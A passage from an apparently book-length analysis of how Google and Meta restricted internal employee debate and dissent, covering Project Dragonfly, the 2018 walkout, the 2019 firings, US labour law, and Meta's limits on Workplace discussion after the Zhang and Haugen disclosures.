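Managers kept Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, out of the forums for more than a year. They briefed only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff and told some they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). One employee said the leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations".

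A few insiders raised safety doubts through Google's formal review process, in which legal, privacy and security teams must review every new product before launch. In January 2017 Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, took on Dragonfly's privacy review. He warned the executives in charge that Chinese users could face interrogation or detention for searching for banned information. Google planned to link searches to users' phone numbers, and the data centres would probably be in China, where the authorities could easily access them.

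Zunger said Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. At one meeting, Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to check whether the system was secure against hackers and whether users would control their own data. "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," he replied, according to Zunger.

The privacy and security teams, six to eight people in all, carried on. Their report ran to more than a dozen pages. It concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to function as part of their policing and surveillance system, and that Google would find it difficult or impossible to refuse government requests, or even to tell users what might happen to their data. Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly put off. When it finally took place in late June 2017, nobody told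 Zunger or the security team, so they missed it. Zunger, who had already decided to leave for another job, never learned what became of the report.

Three other people who worked on the project supported his account. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions. Caesar Sengupta, another executive, wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". Gallagher (2018) pointed out in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that Sengupta had not mentioned his own leading role in the project.

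The review had most of what people want from a formal process, including named reviewers, a procedure and a written record. If Zunger is right, the review failed because managers could keep the reviewers away from the decision-makers.

### The press starts the debate

Most employees first heard of Dragonfly from The Intercept on 1 August 2018. Managers quickly cut off access to documents about the project, then restored it one document at a time, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). Many employees reacted angrily on Memegen and the internal Google+, though some argued for returning to China because a boycott would not "bring any positive change".

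On an internal message board, an employee who had been asked to work on Dragonfly posted a link to the press report and wrote that the project was "just as bad as the leak mentions". The employee had asked to leave the project, and said a vice president would not discuss it without a verbal promise of secrecy. While leaders stayed silent, the forum let someone with first-hand knowledge confirm the report to colleagues who had no other way to check it.

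Staff also circulated a letter in which they said Dragonfly raised "urgent moral and ethical issues" (The Intercept, 2018). As many as 1,400 employees backed it, according to *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* (Meyer, 2018). They used an open forum to ask for a better formal process, in which an ombudsperson appointed by Google would review such issues.

Pichai and Brin discussed Dragonfly at TGIF on 16 August. Pichai said the project had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while now" and that Google was not close to launching a search product in China. Brin said he had known nothing about the project until the press reports. The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018) contrasted Pichai's answer with July instructions from Google's search chief, who told the Dragonfly team to have the product ready to be "brought off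 the shelf and quickly deployed". Team members could have told the meeting about those instructions, but they had reason to fear for their jobs if they did.

During the meeting, someone passed the executives' remarks to Kate Conger, who had covered Maven for Gizmodo and now worked for *The New York Times*. She tweeted them live, MediaPost reported. When her tweets were shown to the audience, one employee stood up and swore at the unknown leaker, and colleagues applauded. Sources told Business Insider that sympathy shifted towards management and that Pichai and Brin now had an excuse to stop discussing China in any depth.

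Colin McMillen, one of Memegen's creators, told Kowitt that the leak "ruined TGIF forever." That may be an exaggeration, but executives have little reason to be franker with staff than with the public if the public can read what they tell staff. The leak also did little for the protesters. Pichai's most important claim was about how close Dragonfly was to launch, and quoting it on Twitter did not help anyone check whether it was true.

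### How Dragonfly ended

Privacy staff eventually did more visible damage to Dragonfly than the forum protests did. Dragonfly's engineers had used searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory owned by Google, to work out which websites they would need to block. Under company procedure, the privacy team should have reviewed this use of search data, but nobody had told them about it. They found out from The Intercept's reporting in August and confronted the executives in charge.

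Google then barred the engineers from using the data. They had to switch to Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these searches differed too much from those in China to be of much use. *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (The Intercept, 2018) cites two sources who said this had effectively stopped the work.

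The reviewers had made a broad argument about human rights in 2017, which executives could put aside, but in 2018 the reviewers could point to a specific breach of procedure. They learned of it only from a journalist, because the secrecy that kept Dragonfly out of the open forums had also kept the facts from the privacy team.

Human rights groups, senators and Vice President Mike Pence also criticised Dragonfly, The Intercept (2018) reported. Google needed Beijing's approval for the project, and the US-China trade war had slowed the talks. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned and wrote to a Senate committee.

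In November, employees published a letter against Dragonfly under their own names. Fong-Jones signed it, although she had earlier refused to discuss Maven with a reporter because talking about product decisions could get her fired, according to Fast Company's *By going public, dissidents at Google will face some huge risks* (2018). By the end of the year, Google had told everyone on Dragonfly that it was reassigning them. So much was happening at once that nobody can say how much the internal debate contributed, but that debate began only after the press had exposed the project.

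### The walkout

In late October 2018 *The New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company considered credible. Rubin said the story contained inaccuracies. On 1 November, employees began walking out in Tokyo, and over the next 25 hours about 20,000 people in 50 cities joined them.

The walkout was about a workplace grievance, and once again reporters had supplied the central fact, but it showed managers how fast staff could organise. In a week, the organisers brought out at least four times as many people as had signed the Maven letter over several months. Joining a walkout is also a bigger step than signing a letter, although Pichai had made this one safer by sending staff a memo of support beforehand. Internet Health Report describes how organisers at Google had repeatedly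 used the company's own communication tools to rally colleagues, with methods that Fong-Jones had helped develop over the years.

Google met one of the organisers' demands by ending forced arbitration, which had required employees to settle disputes with the company in private, but it did not put an employee representative on the board. In April 2019 two organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them. They made the accusation in an internal letter obtained by Fortune (2019). Stapleton wrote that she learned two months after the walkout that Google would demote her, and that it reversed the decision only after she hired a lawyer. Google denied retaliating.

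Tariq Yusuf, a privacy engineer, told Kowitt that the accusation mattered beyond labour relations. Many of the organisers worked in site reliability, the teams that keep Google's most important services running. After a failure, these engineers hold a "blameless postmortem", a review in which people can describe what went wrong without anyone being punished. Yusuf argued that the practice stops working if employees expect retaliation for raising a problem. Google told Kowitt that it had come to rely too heavily on TGIF and was trying single-topic meetings. Later in 2019, it restricted what employees could discuss.

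## Google restricts internal discussion, 2019 to 2022

On 23 August 2019, nearly ten months after the walkout, Google published new community guidelines on how staff should talk to one another at work. According to Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics*, it had issued the first version in June 2018, the month it announced the end of its Maven work. Facebook had adopted a similar rule in January 2019.

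### The August 2019 guidelines

The best-known line in the guidelines discouraged "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story", as Morris reported. Headlines focused on "politics", but the mention of news stories mattered at least as much to employees with doubts about a product. Most employees had first heard of Dragonfly from a news story, so a moderator could have treated much of their discussion of the project as a disruptive debate about the news.

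Google assured staff that they could question the company's activities, but it also banned misleading statements about its products and told staff to speak "with good information". An employee with solid evidence can follow all of this, but if the overlap Ines found in the chatbot's test had turned out to be trivial, a manager could have called her post misleading.

SHRM noted that Google told staff not to "troll, name call or engage in ad hominem attacks about anyone", a rule that covered business partners and public figures as well as colleagues. An employee who thought a government customer would abuse a product therefore had to phrase the warning carefully.

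Each of Google's thousands of mailing lists had a main moderator, who did this in addition to their regular job. Google now added a "community management team" to teach the guidelines and help enforce them. It also reserved the right to remove whole forums, to stop individuals from reading or posting, and to discipline them. It set no fixed penalties and told Business Insider that it would judge each case separately.

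The Central Flagging Tool let employees report a post with one click as confidential, discriminatory, rude, explicit, spam or otherwise worrying. Other members of the group would not learn of the report, but Google would know who made it.

### Need-to-know access to documents

Google had started tightening access to documents before it published the guidelines. In May 2019 Kent Walker, its top lawyer, warned all staff by email that they could be fired for opening "need to know" documents without permission. BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees* reported that the policy dated from 2007 and that Google had updated it in October 2018 without emailing staff about the change. After BuzzFeed News asked about the warning, Walker added that Google typically fired people only for intentional violations that led to leaks, endangered users' privacy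 or harmed colleagues.

Employees objected that Google did not necessarily label these documents, so a person might open one without realising it. One of the employees told BuzzFeed News that organising around Maven and the walkout "would have been much more difficult" under such policies.

Walker defended the limits again on 14 November, in the company's daily newsletter. He argued that Google had become too large to give everyone "the full context on everything", but also that the rules had existed since its early days. Gallagher and Bergen reported that several long-serving employees said on internal message boards that they remembered things differently. Both accounts were partly right, since Google had always kept some projects confidential while leaving most other documents open. An engineering manager called Walker's note "arrogant and infantilizing". Some programmers built a tool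 that let colleagues automatically email Walker every time they opened any document.

Activists had searched the open documents on company systems for evidence of controversial projects and circulated what they found, which some of them called "internal journalism". Gallagher and Bergen describe this research as integral to the campaigns over the Pentagon and China. By late 2019 some employees were afraid that Google would later punish them for clicking on other teams' documents. Google said the fear was unfounded.

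Google wanted employees to follow the guidelines and have good information before they criticised a project, but under the document rules they could lose their jobs for looking for that information in documents that were off limits to them.

### TGIF becomes monthly

BuzzFeed News reported that by spring 2019 Google had stopped keeping permanent recordings of TGIF for staff, and executives no longer took live questions there. An employee who received an evasive answer could no longer follow up on the spot.

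Sundar Pichai announced a larger change by email in mid-November, the day after Walker's note. The Verge's *Google is scaling back its weekly all-hands meetings after leaks* (2019) printed the email in full. From 2020, TGIF would be a monthly meeting about product and business strategy, "with Q&A on the topics being discussed". Google would hold separate town halls on "important workplace issues", and local offices would keep their social gatherings. Engadget's *Google scales back town hall meetings following leaks* (2019) called the existing meeting "bi-weekly", so it may already have become less frequent.

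Pichai gave three reasons. Some employees came for product news and others for answers on different subjects, and he thought the meeting served neither group well. He also said that "a coordinated effort to share our conversations outside of the company after every TGIF" had made candid discussion harder. Finally, only about 25% of staff watched each week, down from 80% a decade earlier, while meetings for individual offices and product areas had become more popular.

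The attendance figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the audience probably grew between 2011 and 2019 even though a much smaller share of the company was watching. In 2011, 80% of Google's roughly 26,000 employees was about 21,000 people. In 2019, a quarter of its more than 100,000 employees was at least 25,000.

The leaks are a better argument, because reporters had quoted the Dragonfly meeting while it was still going on. But limiting questions to the topics under discussion also gave leaders more control over what staff could ask. An employee with doubts about a product on the agenda might have had more time to raise them than before, but someone worried about a secret project would have had to wait for leaders to put it on the agenda.

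### The dismissals of late 2019

On 25 November 2019, Google fired four software engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. It told all staff the same day in an email titled "Securing our data" (De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher, 2019, *Google Fires 4 Employees for Violating Data Security*). Google accused the four of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, including systematically searching for colleagues' work and distributing business information outside the scope of their jobs.

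Duke, Rivers and Waldman had campaigned against Google working for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Rivers told Gallagher and Bergen she had typed "CBP" and "GCP", short for Google Cloud Platform, into an internal portal open to all staff. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), she said at a rally before her dismissal that she had never opened a document labelled "need to know" or shared one with anyone who lacked access to it.

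Google said one of the four had subscribed to colleagues' calendars and received emails about their whereabouts, including medical appointments and family activities, without their knowledge. Berland acknowledged viewing calendars but said they were not private and that Google had punished him under a rule that did not exist at the time. He later testified that he had wanted to find out what role an anti-union consultancy played in the company's censorship of internal criticism (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*).

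Google opened its email by complaining about leaks of employees' names and details. Gizmodo objected that this confused leaking information with looking at it. The distinction matters when employees have doubts about safety, because someone who checks a concern against another team's documents has not leaked anything. But colleagues whose medical appointments appeared in someone else's inbox had good reason to object, even if the calendar settings allowed it.

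In December Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers. She had written a pop-up notice that appeared when colleagues visited the community guidelines or the website of IRI Consultants. The notice read, "Googlers have the right to participate in protected concerted activities."

The NLRB, the US labour agency, issued a complaint in 2020 over two of the five dismissals. It rejected the claims of the other three, then revived them after President Biden replaced the agency's general counsel. A trial began in August 2021 but stalled when Google refused to hand over internal documents, many of them about "Project Vivian", its campaign against unionisation. According to the judge, Google's director of employment law had described the project's aim as engaging employees more positively and convincing them that "unions suck".

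Berland settled separately in 2021. The other four settled in March 2022, along with two colleagues who had accused Google of unlawful questioning and discipline (O'Brien, 2022, *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*). The terms are confidential. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that none of the four got their jobs back and that Google did not have to publish the disputed documents. Google denied retaliating. Spiers, who had wanted reinstatement, called the result "about as much a victory as can be had through the NLRB".

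### Mailing lists and the internal social network

Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune in 2026 that Google had learned from the campaign and begun to "crack down on internal communication", closing many mailing lists and the internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said.

The Maven organisers had relied on these channels. Without them, an employee can still email people she knows, but it is harder to find colleagues she doesn't know who have evidence she needs.

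Nolan did not say when the lists were closed or how many there were, and she had left Google over Maven, so she probably did not see most of the closures. Google also closed the public version of Google+ in 2019 and retired its successor for businesses, Currents, in 2023, so it may have ended the internal network partly for product reasons. Nolan also attributed weak organising to other causes, including layoffs across the industry.

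### The arguments over the restrictions

Google's managers faced more than one problem. Leaks had exposed employees to harassment in 2017, and days before the November dismissals Google had reportedly fired someone for sending colleagues' names and details to the media. Google had also cited growing incivility, and some employees agreed that the arguments were a burden. "We want to focus on our jobs when we come into the workplace," one wrote on an internal board, complaining about a new cycle of outrage every few days.

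Google was also selling more to other businesses, which expected it to keep their data and projects confidential. Apple and Amazon already kept their teams much more separate than Google did. Google maintained that it was not limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns or debate its activities. It told BuzzFeed News that employees had several channels for reporting problems, some anonymous, and that it investigated every allegation of retaliation. By this account, employees who lost access to a document or a live microphone could still raise concerns formally.

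The critics believed Google was restricting the tools used in the Maven and walkout campaigns because those campaigns had worked, and the Project Vivian papers later supported their view of the motive. They also doubted the substitute, since formal complaints about Maven had no effect until the debate moved into the open. Bruce Hahne, a project manager who had joined in 2005, told Gallagher and Bergen that workers were trying to report problems internally but that Google sometimes stopped them from making the information "useful and accessible".

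Some critics wanted moderation. Calou and Miller, of the labour group Coworker.org, write that employees harassed by colleagues on the forums campaigned through the spring of 2018 for Google to moderate content, enforce its code of conduct and explain how it investigated complaints. Google revised the code but made little progress on the rest.

The restrictions are easiest to justify where they fit the harm they address. Moderators can deal with harassment, and cloud customers' files need access limits. Neither problem justifies making an engineer fear punishment for searching an open portal to learn whether her company plans to work for a border agency. No public evidence shows that the measures stopped a particular safety warning, but such a case would be hard to find because it would involve someone not opening a document or not writing a post.

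Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor of management, told Gallagher and Bergen that leaders who change a culture like Google's need to explain the change. Walker made the change harder to explain by insisting that the rules had always been the same.

### What American labour law protects

The First Amendment does not bind private employers, so employees seeking legal protection for what they post at work mostly rely on the National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private-sector workers, whether or not they belong to a union. To be protected, an employee's speech generally must be both "concerted", meaning that the employee acts with or for colleagues or tries to start group action, and for "mutual aid or protection", meaning that it aims to improve working conditions or otherwise help people as employees.

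In 2016, the agency's lawyers applied these tests to the case of Kevin Cernekee, the Google engineer who had questioned a vice president on the internal Google+. Cernekee, who described himself as a Republican, had asked whether Google agreed with employees who wanted colleagues fired for criticising "the Social Justice political agenda", and requested a list of banned opinions. The vice president replied, "don't do what you're doing here."

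In their NLRB memo, the lawyers reasoned that although Cernekee had posted alone, he was continuing a complaint that he and like-minded colleagues had already made together. He wanted to know what could get them disciplined, which is a question about working conditions. The lawyers treated the vice president's reply as an unlawful threat. They also considered whether Cernekee had lost protection through misconduct. They counted in his favour that he had used an internal forum, away from customers, and had not cursed or threatened anyone.

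The lawyers also objected to Google's ban on "disruptive" and "un-businesslike" behaviour, which they thought a reasonable employee could read as a ban on complaining about company policy. Google used the word "disruptive" again in its 2019 guidelines, but by then the board applied a test more favourable to employers.

The case ended in September 2019, less than three weeks after Google published those guidelines. Google agreed to rescind Cernekee's warning and to post notices at its headquarters and at its subsidiary Nest about employees' right to discuss pay, hours and conditions with one another and with the press. Bloomberg Law's *Google Workers Free to Talk Pay, Diversity Under NLRB Settlement* (2019) adds that Google did not have to admit a violation or rehire Cernekee, whom it had fired in 2018. The lawyers had wanted the notices posted nationwide. A Google spokeswoman said the settlement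 did not mention political activity or affect the new guidelines.

In 2014, the board decided in *Purple Communications* that employees with access to company email could use it for protected purposes outside working time, according to the law firm Ogletree. Google asked the board to reconsider that decision and, according to Calou and Miller, filed the second of its two briefs weeks after the walkout.

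In December 2019, three weeks after Google fired the four engineers, the NLRB overturned the 2014 rule by three votes to one. The majority argued in *Caesars Entertainment d/b/a Rio All-Suites Hotel and Casino* (2019) that the earlier decision had undervalued employers' property rights in their computer systems and exaggerated workers' need to use those systems. National Law Review's *NLRB Overrules Purple Communications* (2019) noted that the ruling kept an exception for rare workplaces where email is "the only reasonable means for employees to communicate with one another". The ruling also applies to employers without unions, as the lawyer Shoop pointed out in *Board Overturns Purple Communications, Restores Employer Right to Restrict Email Use*.

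An employer may therefore limit a mailing list to work topics, or close it, but may not enforce the limit selectively against employees discussing their working conditions. Duke said his case was about that kind of selective enforcement.

Google continued to settle disputes about employees' speech. In 2021 it promised workers at a South Carolina data centre that it would not discipline them for discussing pay, according to Bloomberg's *Google Promises Not to Muzzle Staff on Pay, Settling Labor Case*. In 2023 it agreed to pay $27 million to end a lawsuit that began when Nest fired a worker for posting complaints about management on Facebook, according to Albergotti's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* (2023).

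As of late 2026, the 2019 rule on email still appears to stand. Since 2023 the board has presumed a workplace rule unlawful if an employee who depends on the job could reasonably read it as discouraging protected activity. The employer can then defend the rule by giving its business reasons. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) wrote in August that this test had left rules on civility, confidentiality and contact with the media open to challenge. The firm expected the board's new Republican majority to reconsider the test.

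On 23 September that majority dropped a set of tests that gave workers some leeway for losing their temper during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The agency's lawyers had used one of those tests in Cernekee's favour. But the majority relied on procedural findings, so its view of such outbursts remains uncertain, as Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* observed.

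Talk about pay still has stronger legal protection. In May, the NLRB (2026) summarised a federal appeals court decision upholding its finding that an employer had unlawfully fired someone for creating and sharing a salary spreadsheet.

### Whether the law covers a safety doubt

The law probably does not cover a doubt about a product's safety if only customers are at risk. Ines's post about the medicines chatbot was meant to protect patients and was not about her pay, hours or treatment at work, so she would struggle to show that it was for the mutual aid or protection of employees.

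The Google dismissals might have clarified whether the National Labor Relations Act also protects organising over ethical concerns, as the engineers' side wanted. The engineers had objected to CBP as a customer, and a lawyer for Google told the NLRB that employees have no right to protest the company's choice of clients. The 2022 settlement ended the case before the judge could decide.

Ines would have a better claim if she tied her doubt to working conditions, for example by complaining with her colleagues that managers gave testers too little time and then blamed them for errors. That would still be a complaint about conditions even though patients would also benefit. She might also ask whether Google-style rules on misleading statements allowed staff to post failed test results. Under the reasoning in Cernekee's case, the law could protect that question more readily than the doubt behind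 it.

An employee who posts a warning would still have to show that she was acting with colleagues or trying to get them to act, and the first person to post often has no colleagues supporting her yet. The National Labor Relations Board currently considers all the circumstances when deciding whether one employee's action counts as concerted. Its general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the board to abandon that test, according to Labor Relations Update's *On the Chopping Block* (2026). A narrower test would mainly put at risk the person who speaks first, before colleagues can add their evidence.

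Even a winning claim may come too late to help. Eidelson noted that the board can order an employer to rehire someone with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, and that appeals can last for years. Separate whistleblower laws protect some people who report unlawful conduct, but a company can release a badly tested product without breaking any law.

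## Facebook's Workplace and Meta's limits on debate, 2016 to 2026

Employees of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, debated internally on Workplace, the enterprise social network that the company began selling to other businesses in 2016. Workplace looked much like Facebook, with a news feed, groups and comments. Product teams announced launches there, and researchers posted their findings. Departing employees wrote farewell notes, known as badge posts, that colleagues across the company could read.

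Some of those researchers worked on what Facebook calls integrity, the effort to find and limit fake accounts, hate speech and misinformation on its products. Facebook's integrity teams posted measurements of harm on the same network where their colleagues argued about company policy, whereas Google's campaigners against Project Maven had strong objections but little technical evidence. After a few days, Facebook was showing one test account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content, CBS News reported. A 2021 study estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower*.

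### Sophie Zhang's farewell memo

Sophie Zhang, a junior data scientist, spent much of her time at Facebook looking for fake accounts that politicians used to mislead their own citizens. She told the Associated Press that she did this outside her official job, in her spare time and with her managers' knowledge (Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower*).

In Honduras, Zhang found crude bots and a troll farm that an employee of the president was running openly. She told her manager, her manager's manager, the threat intelligence team and many of the integrity teams. Everyone agreed that it was bad, but not on whose job it was to stop it, and Facebook took almost a year to act. Zhang concluded that whether the company dealt with a case was "entirely a function of how much I yelled".

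Center for Humane Technology's *A Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), the notes to a podcast interview with Zhang, both credits and blames Facebook's culture for this. Open dissent let a junior employee reach senior decision-makers, but a company that listens most to its loudest people can easily neglect everyone else. Zhang sometimes got quick action by finding a colleague who came from the affected country or had a personal stake in it. That is a good use of an open network, but it doesn't work for a country with no natives on the staff.

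In the Honduras case, many people had the information and nobody disputed it, so more readers would not have helped much. Someone had to be given the duty to decide, and a formal reporting process with a named recipient and a deadline would have done that. The recipient could still have shelved the report, as Google's executives apparently did with the privacy review of Dragonfly.

Facebook acted faster when pressure came from outside the company. Zhang said that most takedowns in small countries followed tips from opposition groups, charities, reporters or intelligence agencies, but nobody outside Facebook was complaining about Honduras. According to the memo excerpts in HuffPost, a manager told her, as a compliment, that most of the world beyond the West was "the Wild West", with her as its "part-time dictator".

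Facebook fired her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a memo of about 7,800 words on the internal network. In its opening, included in an excerpt from *The Guardian* on the Social Science Research Council's website, she said that Facebook was dismissing her "for poor performance" and that she had found several national governments abusing the platform on a vast scale. "We simply didn't care enough to stop them," she wrote. According to the MIT Technology Review article quoted in beSpacific's *She risked everything to expose Facebook. Now she's telling her story*, she had identified such abuse in dozens of countries, including India, Mexico, Afghanistan and South Korea.

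Zhang had turned down $64,000 in severance because it came with a promise not to disparage Facebook, and HuffPost reported that this refusal left her free to send the memo to the whole company. Few employees can afford to turn down that much money. Departing employees can be frank in a farewell note because they have no job left to lose, but they also lose their accounts, so they cannot answer colleagues who ask for the data or offer a correction.

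BuzzFeed News soon published parts of an abridged version of the memo. Zhang had also put the memo on her website, and The Conversationalist (2021) reported that Facebook pressed the hosting company to take down the site and its domain name. Facebook had already decided to dismiss Zhang when she wrote the memo, although The Conversationalist presents her dismissal as punishment for whistleblowing. Zhang told Ortutay that she had been underperforming in her official role and that the company had gradually lost patience with her election work.

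Facebook did not dispute Zhang's facts. It replied that it had specialised teams for such abuse and had taken down more than 150 coordinated networks, about half of them domestic. Zhang compared this to a husband who, when his wife asks whether he did the dishes yesterday, says that he always prioritises clean dishes. The figure shows that Facebook was doing a good deal of this work, but it does not explain why the Honduras case took a year.

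### The papers Frances Haugen copied

Frances Haugen, a product manager, joined Facebook in 2019 and left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents and research (Morris (2021), in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*). Haugen mostly copied other people's work, whereas Zhang had written mainly about her own findings. Haugen could collect so much because Facebook left this work open to staff far outside the teams that produced it.

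She gave the documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to support complaints against the company, and her lawyers gave them to Congress. Seventeen American news organisations then reviewed redacted copies. CBS News noted that the files included employees' comments as well as research and presentations, so outsiders could see how staff had reacted to the findings.

Some of the fiercest comments came after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Zuckerberg wrote on Workplace that evening that he was saddened by the "mob violence", and many employees who replied were angry with Facebook. According to WHYY's *The Facebook Papers*, the company rushed out technical measures to limit incitement and banned Trump the next day. Staff argued about whether leaders should have acted before the riot.

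Haugen did not think that more internal argument would help. She told CBS News that "person after person after person" had tackled these problems inside the company and worn themselves out. She wanted to take enough documents "that no one can question that this is real". In a conversation with the reporter Jeff Horwitz, published by Tech Policy Press, she said that, like Zhang, she worried most about countries where people do not speak English.

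The leaked papers are better evidence that staff raised warnings than that leaders ignored them. Researchers usually write up the fixes they propose, but executives may reject them in meetings without posting their reasons on Workplace. Still, Haugen had worked alongside these teams, and her account of exhausted colleagues fits Zhang's.

In May 2021 Zhang said that Facebook had historically given staff regular access to Zuckerberg, but that fear of leaks was changing this. In October, a week after Haugen testified to the Senate, Facebook told employees that it would make some discussion groups on safety and elections private and remove people who did not work on those topics, *The New York Times* reported. A spokesperson, Dani Lever, called the company's approach "a work in progress" and said Facebook was "committed to an open culture", according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook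 whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*.

Facebook had a real security reason for this as well as an embarrassing one, since a detailed post about how it catches fake accounts would be very useful to the people who run them. But need-to-know access depends on a person's official duties, and Zhang had looked for political manipulation outside hers. Under the new arrangement, someone in her position might never have seen the groups where the experts talked, and the colleague from the affected country, who could get a case moving, might not have seen them either.

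### From one banned topic to a list

By then, Facebook had been restricting what staff could say on Workplace for some time. It banned discussion of abortion in 2019, but the public learned of the ban only in May 2022, when The Verge obtained the text of the company's Respectful Communication Policy. The ban, which Fortune quoted, covered "opinions or debates about abortion being right or wrong" as well as arguments over abortion's availability. The Verge found no similar ban on discussing immigration, transgender rights or Black Lives Matter.

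Len Niehoff, a law professor, found the choice of topic unusual. He told Fortune that an employee might argue that singling out a subject so closely connected with women's health was sex discrimination, though he did not predict that such a claim would succeed. In June 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion, Meta again told workers not to discuss the matter openly.

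The Community Engagement Expectations (CEE) of December 2022 extended this approach to a list. Lori Goler, Meta's head of people, announced them on an internal forum in a post with Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product. Robison reported the banned subjects:

- health matters such as abortion and whether vaccines work
- legal matters such as pending legislation
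- political matters such as elections and political movements
- the ownership of weapons and the right to own them

Goler wrote that Meta had chosen topics that it had "seen to be very disruptive in the past". She acknowledged the "trade-off" that Meta would "no longer allow for every type of expression at work". Her three principles were to focus on the mission, work with respect and protect company information. Meta would also stop signing advocacy letters on subjects outside its core business, limiting its own political speech as well as its employees'.

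The rules exempted people whose jobs required them to discuss a restricted topic. They also covered only internal channels, so employees could say what they liked on their own social media accounts. A Facebook engineer could post publicly about an election on Facebook, for example, but not on Workplace.

The exemption protects the specialists, which is probably enough in ordinary cases. Zhang's case is harder because her warnings were about elections and political movements, which her job did not cover. Her managers knew about the work, so a sensible moderator might have let her continue. But she would have depended on that moderator's judgement while spending her days trying to persuade other teams to take an interest.

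### The Gaza letter, Dana White and CEE Watch

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza began, a group of Meta employees circulated a letter to their leaders, asking Meta to acknowledge the Palestinians who had died and to be open about "internal and external censorship". Saima Akhter, a data scientist in the group, said the letter collected nearly 500 signatures and nearly 100 personal testimonies. She said leaders then deleted it, removed copies from employees' drives and emails, and never addressed it again (Royle (2024), in *Meta employee calls out 'toxic' rules*).

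Akhter also said that Meta investigated her and locked her out of its internal systems for two months. Fortune published her account while waiting for comment from Meta. If her account is accurate, deleting copies from people's drives went well beyond moderating a forum, because a moderator who takes down a post leaves its author free to send it to someone else.

The letter combined a political opinion about a war with a concern that Meta's own products, Facebook and Instagram, were wrongly removing posts about Palestinians. A 51-page Human Rights Watch report supported that concern, alleging "systemic and global" censorship of such content. Meta said that it had removed more than 795,000 pieces of content after the attack for breaking its policy on dangerous organisations, including posts that praised Hamas. Both could be true, because a company removing that many posts can correctly remove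 a great deal of praise for terrorism and still make many mistakes. Staff could have checked a sample of the removals, but Akhter said that anything they posted internally about Palestine was taken down.

Meta's next well-known dispute began in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, was joining the board. Some employees replied on Workplace with jokes and congratulations. Others pointed out that a video showed White slapping his wife in a nightclub. Moderators removed critical comments under the CEE's civility rule and also deleted some posts asking why, according to 404 Media's *Facebook Deletes Internal Employee Criticism of New Board Member Dana White*. A moderator said that colleagues had flagged the comments. The same week, Zuckerberg publicly promised that Meta would return to its "roots around free expression".

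Most of the comments about White had nothing to do with safety, but the rule could easily affect comments that do. Directors oversee how a company handles serious risks, so an employee who believed the board had ignored a warning about a product could hardly say so without criticising a director.

Moderators did leave some criticism up, as Meta's spokesperson pointed out to HR Brew. *Meta is changing its content moderation guidelines and fact-checking systems*, the resulting article, covered the debate over the looser content rules that Meta announced that week. An employee asked how the new policy fitted the company's values and which gay and transgender groups, if any, it had consulted. Someone from the policy team answered that the "core values have not changed". The question stayed visible, but the quoted reply does not mention consultation.

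A month later Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, answered an employee's critical comment about the company's changes by suggesting that the person consider working elsewhere, according to *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Tells Employees To 'Consider Working Elsewhere'* (Dorisca, 2025). Even when moderators remove nothing, a remark like that from a senior executive can discourage other people from commenting, because everyone in the thread can read it.

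Employees also complained that posts disappeared without a clear explanation. Some formed a group called CEE Watch to record the removals and press for more openness about them, according to TelecomLive's *Facebook parent Meta's rules*, a summary of a Business Insider report. Such a record is useful even to people who support the rules, because without one nobody outside the moderation team can tell whether it is deleting insults or inconvenient facts. An employee deciding whether to post a warning also has to guess whether the rules allow it.

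### The case for narrower debate

Zhang's experience supplies one of the best arguments for restricting debate. If leaders act on whatever draws the loudest reaction, each argument about abortion or an election makes it harder for a warning about Honduras that few people are discussing to get their attention. A company cannot easily tell its staff to care less about politics, but it can keep political arguments out of the workplace, and Meta's rules left employees free to argue elsewhere.

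Banning a topic may also be fairer than moderating it post by post. A ban on discussing abortion restricts both sides equally, and no moderator has to decide which of two sincere colleagues has been hateful. The employees who suffer most in such debates are often their subject. Even if they stay out of the debate, they may have to work with someone who has just argued that something is wrong with them. Leaks can also expose them to hostile outsiders, as happened at Google in 2017.

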